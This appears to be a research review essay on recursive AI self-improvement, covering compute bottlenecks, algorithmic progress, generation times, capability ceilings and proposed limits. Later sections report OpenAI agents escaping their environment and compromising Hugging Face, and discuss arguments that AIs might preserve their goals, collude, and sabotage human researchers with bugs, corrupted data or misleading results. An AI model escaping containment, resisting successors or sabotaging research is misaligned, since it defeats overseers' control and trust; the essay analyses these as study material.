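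They don't say which analysis is right. The first uses better data, but its result changes when they add the size of training runs to the calculation, which it should not. The second depends on their weakest figure, a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which 90 per cent of its research and development compute went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The two figures may define research compute differently, but the gap shows that outsiders know little about it.

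Both results are also hard to apply to recursive self-improvement (RSI), because the data come from years when companies typically doubled or tripled their staff annually. Full automation could quickly multiply research labour a hundredfold, and two inputs that replace each other easily when their amounts change a little may stop doing so when they change a lot.

### Making the same compute go further

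AI researchers could get more from the same chips by running smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, researchers can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size experiment would use. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second model as a fixed multiplier, which doesn't change their conclusion. But if AI systems keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests, the multiplier grows, and labour replaces compute after all.

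Better choice of experiments would help too. If five ideas in a hundred work, a researcher who could identify all five in advance would need to run only five tests instead of a hundred. Better judgment could not reduce the number further unless it also produced better ideas.

AI can also make the code more efficient. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of a language model by 1 per cent. Faster code lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. But as Whitfill and Wu point out, it also lets the company train a larger frontier model. If it does, and its experiments have to match that model in size, it can't run any more of them than before.

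Past discoveries give some support to those who doubt that compute would be a bottleneck. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 pretraining improvements found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required was doubling every year. A company whose supply of chips stopped growing could therefore find the next discoveries much harder to make than the last.

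Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needed direct experiments. The most informative one would randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or it could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected twice the researchers to help almost as much as doubling both, compute would not be much of a bottleneck.

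### Improvements that need large models

Compute may also limit how much a company gains from an idea it has already found. An earlier study estimated that algorithms for pretraining language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the innovations they tested made training less than ten times as efficient.

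Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress when they compared models of different sizes. The Transformer replaced an older network design called the LSTM, and its advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolate an advantage of about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. The other big change was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

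Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. Their extrapolation also covers only pretraining. Nobody has measured as cleanly whether reinforcement learning works better at scale, though Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers it likely. But their method is encouraging for anyone hoping to save compute, because they detected an advantage that matters most in huge models by training tiny ones at several sizes and observing the trend.

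If most improvements depend on scale, past progress overstates what a company could achieve on fixed chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company lacks the compute to make use of the better algorithms.

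Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the effect but thinks it is small, given how companies probably measure their progress. In his invented example, a company trains its best model with 100 units of compute in 2025 and 300 units in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 1,000 units to match the 2026 model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. Part of that gain appears only because the second run was larger. At 100 units, the new algorithms might do as well as the old ones would with 250, a 2.5-fold gain.

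On a logarithmic scale, the correction removes about a quarter of the measured progress. It would reduce an estimated return to research of 2 to about 1.5, which still allows acceleration. But it would reduce an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9, which is too low, so even a small correction could determine whether progress accelerates if the true figure is close to 1.

The historical pattern might also change if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because their companies kept buying more chips. With a fixed number of chips, they would have more reason to look for other kinds of improvement. Forethought says that larger scales may make new improvements possible, so a company that automated its research with far more compute than today's companies have might have more improvements left to find than past trends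 suggest.

Anthropic's recent models show how much progress is possible without enormous training runs. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks the largest models probably used more.

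Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because final training runs are only one use of a company's compute. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Kaplan's figures therefore weaken the case that the size of the final training run limits progress, but they are little evidence of whether experiments do.

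Gundlach's result is also compatible with them, since 10²⁶ operations is a large enough scale for scale-dependent algorithms to work well. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is a similar case. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek achieved this largely with better algorithms, but the most effective ones work best at scale.

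Companies are increasing their compute. If Anthropic's annual spending quadrupled each year, it would rise from about $40 billion to more than $2.5 trillion in three years. Few companies could pay for that unless AI greatly increased their revenue. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

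### Data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress is progress in data. A company that trains a better model with the same compute may have used a better training method, or it may have removed bad text or bought better example answers. Standard measures count all of these as algorithmic efficiency. For this reason, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also describes "algorithmic progress" as a somewhat misleading name.

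If Millidge is right, an AI that is brilliant at designing networks could still run short of the data it needs to train a better successor. How serious this would be depends on the kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text gives a boost that companies can get only once. Data for later training is easier to expand, and AI can help to make it. For coding, an AI can write thousands of new problems and the tests that score the answers.

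Research judgment is harder to teach this way because the results needed as training examples take so long to arrive. A thousand AI agents could pursue different directions at once, but each would need its own compute. Compute and time could therefore limit the data available for training the abilities that AI most lacks.

Other researchers doubt that data will be a serious limit. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 2024 study which found that most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from the same data. If that continues, better algorithms will reduce the need for new data. Forethought cites a finding that filtering training data helps models trained with little compute but can hurt those trained with a great deal, which goes against part of Millidge's argument.

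### Human review

People can limit the process if they check AI's output too slowly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and treats them as complements. Better technology lets the same chips supply more AI labour and makes AI able to take over some of the human tasks.

Adding more AI labour soon stops helping if people still have to do part of the work. In the earlier example, people did 10 per cent of it, so the speed-up could never exceed tenfold. More capable AI raises that limit. If the next generation takes over half of the remaining human work, the limit rises from 10 to 20 times. If it takes over only a tenth, the limit rises to about 11 times. A company could therefore run vast numbers of AI researchers and still progress slowly if each generation left people with almost as much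 to do as the last.

Review differs from most other human tasks because a company can do less of it. Suppose agents submit 1,000 code changes a day and the engineers can check 200. The company can make the other 800 wait, let AI check them, or accept them unchecked. Only waiting slows the research. AI reviewers are fast, but a reviewer with the same training as the agent that wrote the code may miss the same mistakes. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues expected that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

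Human review is therefore a weak limit on speed by itself, though it could be a strong one if laws or agreements between companies required it. To enforce such a rule, outsiders would need to know how much review companies do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some relevant measures, including how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee the actions of AI agents.

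### Progress only where results are easy to check

The loop only requires AI to be good at improving algorithms, so AI research might accelerate while broad capability lags behind. Cunningham and colleagues work out that broad capability accelerates only if the loop is strong enough to make up for any fall in how much each further gain in algorithmic efficiency helps with other work.

Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, so growth in efficiency speeds up by itself. Once algorithms are ten times as efficient, their efficiency is growing about 1.6 times as fast as at the start. If each 1 per cent gain in efficiency now adds only half as much broad capability as it did at the start, broad capability grows at about 80 per cent of its original pace, even though the research that produces it is accelerating.

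Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a narrow acceleration could become a broad one. An AI system working only to improve its benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use, which would help in almost every field. So a narrow acceleration would not be good evidence that wider effects were still far away.

During the kind of growth spurt described earlier, the loop can also stall inside AI research itself if AI improves only some parts of training. Suppose two processes start with equal compute. Once AI has made one nine times as efficient as the other, it has to improve that process five times as fast as before to keep the same overall pace.

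Nobody outside Anthropic can rule out that its recent doubling of pace is a spurt of this kind. In the early months, the total gain would look much the same whether AI were speeding up every part of training or only the easiest parts. A company could show which was happening by reporting gains separately for areas such as chip code, network design, data and reinforcement learning. If the parts that used to improve slowly were also speeding up, a stall would be less likely.

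### Whether one company could do it alone

The economist Robin Hanson raised a more general objection in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that economic growth comes from a vast number of mostly small innovations, made by many people and firms that copy and trade with one another. No toolmaker has ever taken over the world economy by using its own tools to make better tools, because a toolmaker gets most of what it needs from elsewhere. Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way, with many systems improving together and none staying far ahead for long.

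Yudkowsky replied that an AI would not need to trade for most of its improvements, because it could change its own design and use the result at once. He also thought that AI systems with different designs would have difficulty sharing what they had learned, so one project could pull ahead. His comparison with chimpanzees applies here too, since no amount of trade among chimpanzees could have produced human abilities.

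Later developments have given both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone and within days surpassed the version that had beaten a world champion. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that one fairly simple system could overtake a large body of human knowledge. Hanson answered that Go was one narrow task. Today's language models are much more general, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better, but they learned from text that millions of people wrote, and rival companies copy one another's methods, both of which fit Hanson's.

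Automated research would weaken Hanson's argument about ideas more than his argument about other inputs. A company whose AI did the work of 200,000 researchers might no longer need many ideas from outside. It would still have to buy chips and electricity from firms that were improving much more slowly. If labour can't replace compute, the company's progress would depend on how quickly those firms could deliver.

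## Where the process would stop

A shortage of chips or electricity would slow recursive self-improvement (RSI), but it could still go far. Each round might need some minimum time, which would end the acceleration but not the progress. Progress itself could end if capability reached a ceiling, or if the people in charge or the AI systems doing the research decided to stop. AI's level compared with people would be very different depending on which of these happened.

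### How short a round can get

In the growth equation, any gain in efficiency adds to research effort at once. In practice, AI systems have to design, train and test a successor before it can do any research. Ord calls the time each round takes the "generation time", by analogy with populations and epidemics.

In Solomonoff's speed explosion, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the whole infinite series takes four years. After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast, and infinitely many more doublings have to fit into the remaining 34 hours. On a graph, speed would climb towards a vertical line at the four-year mark. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

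Ord proves a theorem about when this can happen. Let Tₙ be the length of round n, and let ΔAₙ be the amount by which that round raises capability. Capability goes to infinity by some fixed date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

If the round times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount to capability. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never rise by more than that total. But if the round times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date and carry capability past every level.

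Enormous gains therefore can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Suppose the rounds last 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on, which adds up to infinity. About 12,000 rounds finish in the first ten years, the last of them in about 40 minutes. Capability is still finite at that point, however much each round adds, because the number of rounds is finite. If round n instead lasts the slightly shorter 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many rounds finish within about 101 years. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on are then enough to produce a singularity.

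If no round can be shorter than some minimum, infinitely many rounds would take infinite time, which rules out a singularity. Growth could still be extremely fast. For example, suppose A follows the equation dA/dt = A², starting at 1, with time measured in years. With instant feedback, A becomes infinite after one year. If A rises by A² only once a year, it is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after six years, about 10 trillion.

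Real loops differ in length. Ord's examples range from seconds for redesigning a scaffold, through months for improving pretraining, to decades for replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on today's chips. Testing can lengthen a short loop. Weco's AIDE² edited only a scaffold, but it averaged about two hours per proposal because it tested new versions on a set of research tasks.

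The shortest loops are the easiest to repeat, but each improves only a small part of the system. Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold to run out of improvements quickly if its model stays the same. So far, self-editing agents have levelled off in this way. Further progress then requires a slower loop, such as training a new model. AI could shorten the slower loops too, such as by making training more efficient, but each probably has some minimum length.

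Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. The doubling time of capability is not a substitute, because it can shrink towards zero even if each round takes as long as ever. Rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is coming. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it would grow about 310-fold in a year but still be finite on every later date.

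A minimum generation time limits how fast AI can improve but doesn't cap its capability, so AI could still go far beyond human ability, only later than a model with instant feedback would predict. The process also wouldn't necessarily be safe. Ord points out that if RSI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Ceilings on capability

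Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, beginning with the limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it could lose a game if it started at a big enough disadvantage. It would also be unable to make some predictions. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, making the initial measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, however intelligent the forecaster. Genewein and colleagues warn that a superintelligent AI would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate.

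Intelligence may also depend on resources. A mind that used the energy of all 200 billion stars in the galaxy might be more capable than one that used only the Sun, but it would take a very long time to build because nothing can travel faster than light. A civilisation that spread outwards at a constant speed for 1,000 years would need another 260 years to double the volume it occupied, and the next doubling would take longer.

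The type of hardware sets a lower ceiling, since even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. One physical limit concerns heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

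1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Suppose an AI chip draws 1,000 watts and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation uses 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If an operation has to erase 100 bits, it must use at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so a chip that reached this minimum could do about 1.7 million times as many operations with the same electricity. The 100 bits is only a guess, and with 1,000 bits the possible improvement falls to about 170,000 times. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do better than either figure.

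An improvement of 1.7 million times is about 21 doublings. In Solomonoff's example, the 21st doubling would take one minute, which would have to be enough time to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. If each generation took at least three months, the 21 doublings would take eight years instead of four. This minimum would therefore rule out the singularity long before chips reached the heat limit.

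The same limit gives no reason to expect hardware to stop improving at the human level. A human brain uses about 20 watts. One common but very uncertain estimate is that it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which works out to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. On these figures, the brain is about 25 times as efficient as the chip but still uses about 70,000 times the minimum energy.

Forethought has also considered how far AI could advance if chips and chip production improved along with software. According to an online abstract of *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), each feedback loop could increase effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. This is far more than the heat calculation allows for chip efficiency alone, so the figure is more plausible as a total for all the loops.

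The next ceiling on Ord's list is the type of algorithm. Even the best possible neural network might be much less intelligent than some other program using the same compute. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years, while most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If those models were roughly as capable as a person, which is debatable, matching the brain's efficiency would cut their training compute by a factor of less than 100.

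Software may eventually become more efficient than the brain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how much more efficient it could get. Davidson interviewed people about possible sources of improvement, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He included further fundamental improvements after a reviewer pointed out they were possible. But he calls these estimates especially speculative and accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range used in the paper's simulations. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

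Training data could also limit how far a system improves. Ord notes that existing data contain little of what people know but don't put into words, or of the context in which they act. A system might therefore excel at mathematics but lack the practical knowledge that a nurse or mechanic picks up on the job. More data could raise this limit, but some would take a long time to collect.

Finally, the process could stall much earlier because of a weakness in the AI that began it. Chalmers gives a simple example in which each gain is half the last, so intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. If early stalls are possible, two projects that began with different systems could finish at very different levels of ability. Ord points out that writers often assume instead that an intelligence explosion would end close to perfect rationality.

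Physical limits seem to lie far above human ability, but the process could stop much closer to it if data ran short or progress stalled early. AI would then probably be better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Current models already solve open problems in mathematics but have large gaps elsewhere, and that unevenness could remain.

### When a score reaches infinity

A capability score can go to infinity without anything physically impossible happening. Suppose the score, A, is the average number of tasks per failure. A system that fails at one task in ten scores 10, one that fails at one in a thousand scores 1,000, and one that never fails has an infinite score, yet the success rate has only risen from 90 to 100 per cent. Ord compares this to a singularity that physicists once found in their description of the edge of a black hole. That singularity came from the coordinates they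 were using.

METR's time horizon is similar. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at tasks of any length, if they resembled the ones in METR's tests. It might still be uncreative, need far more examples than a person to learn something new, or be unable to keep learning while in use. Another system might solve much harder computer tasks with much less compute.

Even with unlimited effective compute, today's kinds of network and training might not produce good results in fields where no program can reliably score the answers. A singularity in algorithmic efficiency could therefore largely remove the problems limited by computation and still leave AI below human ability in some important respects.

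Chalmers conceded that his argument might fail if intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale. Taking logarithms can turn exponential growth into a straight line, but it can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. For this reason, Ord considers the choice between a score and its logarithm much less important than whether the score covers enough kinds of ability.

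### From human speed to a plateau

Ord thinks that a minimum generation time and a ceiling could both affect the same explosion, one after the other, so that progress would go through four phases. The table illustrates these phases with invented numbers. Capability doubles every round until it nears a ceiling of about a billion times the starting level. The first round lasts six months, and AI makes each round 10 per cent shorter than the last until rounds reach a minimum of one month.

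| Phase | Length of a round | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|
| People do the research | 6 months | Doubles every six months |
| AI takes over more of it | Falls from 6 months to 1 over about four years | Speeds up continuously |
| AI does all of it at full speed | 1 month | Doubles every month for about a year |
| Capability nears the ceiling | 1 month | Slows, then stops |

If the rounds could keep shrinking by 10 per cent forever, infinitely many would fit into five years. In the example, they reach the one-month minimum after 17 rounds, which take a little over four years. Capability then grows exponentially at a steady rate, doubling six times as fast as it did at the start. The doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic would fit the start of the second phase, but also a temporary growth spurt.

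The ceiling would be hard to see from below. Ord uses the standard equation for growth that levels off,

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below it. When A is 1 per cent of K, it grows at 99 per cent of the unrestricted rate, a difference too small for any current test to detect. At half the ceiling, growth has fallen to half the unrestricted rate. Fewer than six doublings separate the two points, which would be less than a year at the fastest pace in the example.

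The slowdown could have a different cause, such as the difficulty of managing an ever larger and more complicated system. In that case, progress might stop well before the AI was as good as its hardware allowed. Genewein and colleagues also expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows when the slowdown would begin. They recommend tracking both the obstacles and how much of its own research AI has automated.

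### Whether AI systems would build their successors

The process might also stop if the AI systems doing the research refused to continue. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI capable of improving itself would often have good reason not to. People have reason to fear a more capable AI whose goals differ from theirs, and an AI about to build a more capable successor would be in the same position.

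An AI that tries to copy its goals into a successor could fail. Salib gives the example of an AI trained to make paper clips. During training, it earns points for each clip, but it may learn to value bending metal, because that is how it earns the points. If it trains a successor with the same scoring rule, the successor may discover that casting clips is faster and learn to value casting. The successor would make more clips, but the original AI would regard it as a rival that was using up metal.

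Experimenters have seen smaller versions of this. They rewarded one AI for opening chests, each of which required a key, and trained it in places with more chests than keys. When they moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake. To pass on its real goals, an AI would have to find them among its billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to do this reliably.

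An AI might not solve the problem by making many small changes to itself. If one of the changes altered its goals, the altered system would aim to keep the new ones. Salib concedes that an AI might be able to predict such a shift and stop just before it, but doubts this would work unless the AI could rigorously monitor the relevant parameters.

Whether an AI would pause depends on the order in which it gained three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a successor with different goals, and controlling a successor's goals. An AI that recognised the danger but could not prevent it would wait, while one that could already control its successor's goals would have no reason to. Salib expects recognising the danger to come first because it is the easiest. Most people can follow the argument, few can improve a frontier model, and nobody has solved the problem of controlling a more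 capable AI's goals. In that case, AI would plateau at roughly the level of an average human, "at least if AIs have their way."

Salib also considers the reverse order, in which controlling a successor's goals is easier than improving AI. Self-improving systems would then not need to pause, but people, who can already improve AI, should soon be able to control its goals as well. This is reassuring only if people and AI gain these abilities in much the same order, and AI's uneven progress so far makes that doubtful.

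*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view, arguing that AIs able to improve themselves probably will because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib argues that it helps only if the goal survives the improvement. The two positions partly agree, since the essay also predicts that an AI would be selective about how it changes.

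A more damaging objection is that many improvements don't change an AI's goals. Faster chip code would let a company run more copies of the same model without retraining it. Salib replies that exact copies could still become rivals if each cared only about what it achieved itself, and that an AI seeking faster hardware might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. But AI companies already buy the chips and run the copies, so an AI's reluctance to create new goals would do little to prevent an explosion in which AI labour becomes cheaper and more plentiful.

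Selection also works against a lasting pause. If some systems refused to help build their successors, developers would retrain them or use others that agreed. The systems that improved AI the most might then be those least inclined to preserve their goals. Salib thinks AI systems might prevent this by cooperating, since they could inspect one another's code and there would be few of them at first. They might even obstruct human researchers by adding bugs, corrupting data or producing misleading results, which could slow RSI but would mean that people had already lost control of their research.

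So far, AI systems have done much of this work without progress levelling off. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol trained a smaller model largely by itself, and both companies' models do AI research that an average person could not. Salib's argument applies only to systems that pursue goals and understand how a successor might threaten them, so it could still be right about later systems. But it gives little reason to expect the process to stop at the human level, because AI can do much of the work without having such goals.

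### Limits that people choose

People could stop the process at a level of their choosing, and by late 2026 some of the companies driving it were asking for limits. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment (making an AI's goals match its developers') and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response.

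On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before exceeding each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on the limits together.

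In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little unfair, since a company that could not show adequate safeguards would have to stop. But the limits would move whenever companies passed a safety test, so they would probably allow AI to exceed human ability by a wide margin, as long as the safeguards kept up.

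A limit also requires a measurement. Altman and Brockman refer to perplexity after pretraining, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, and lower is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, on internal code that it keeps out of its models' training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. At 2.1, a model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

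Anthropic's Kaplan objected that perplexity misses what happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scored 142.5 because it had undergone more reinforcement learning. If a doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, as on Epoch AI's similar index, the later training had the same effect as multiplying effective compute by about 11, and none of that gain would have counted toward a limit on perplexity. Kaplan warned that companies facing such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, possibly "a more dangerous path".

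Companies also measure perplexity on their own private code, so their figures are not comparable. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays includes outside checks, while Kaplan suggested placing evaluators inside the companies. Even with a good measure, agreeing on a pace would be difficult. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had presented OpenAI's staff with three industry proposals for pacing AI. It predicted that the company would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree.

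Governments or companies could instead limit speed. Besides monthly limits on capability gains, Ord mentions compulsory pauses at certain capability levels. A compulsory gap between generations would be simpler to check, and by his theorem it would rule out a singularity. But it would not limit how much more capable each generation could be than the last. In the example where A rises by A² in every round, capability could still grow 10 trillion-fold in three years with a six-month gap, so the size of each jump would need a limit too.
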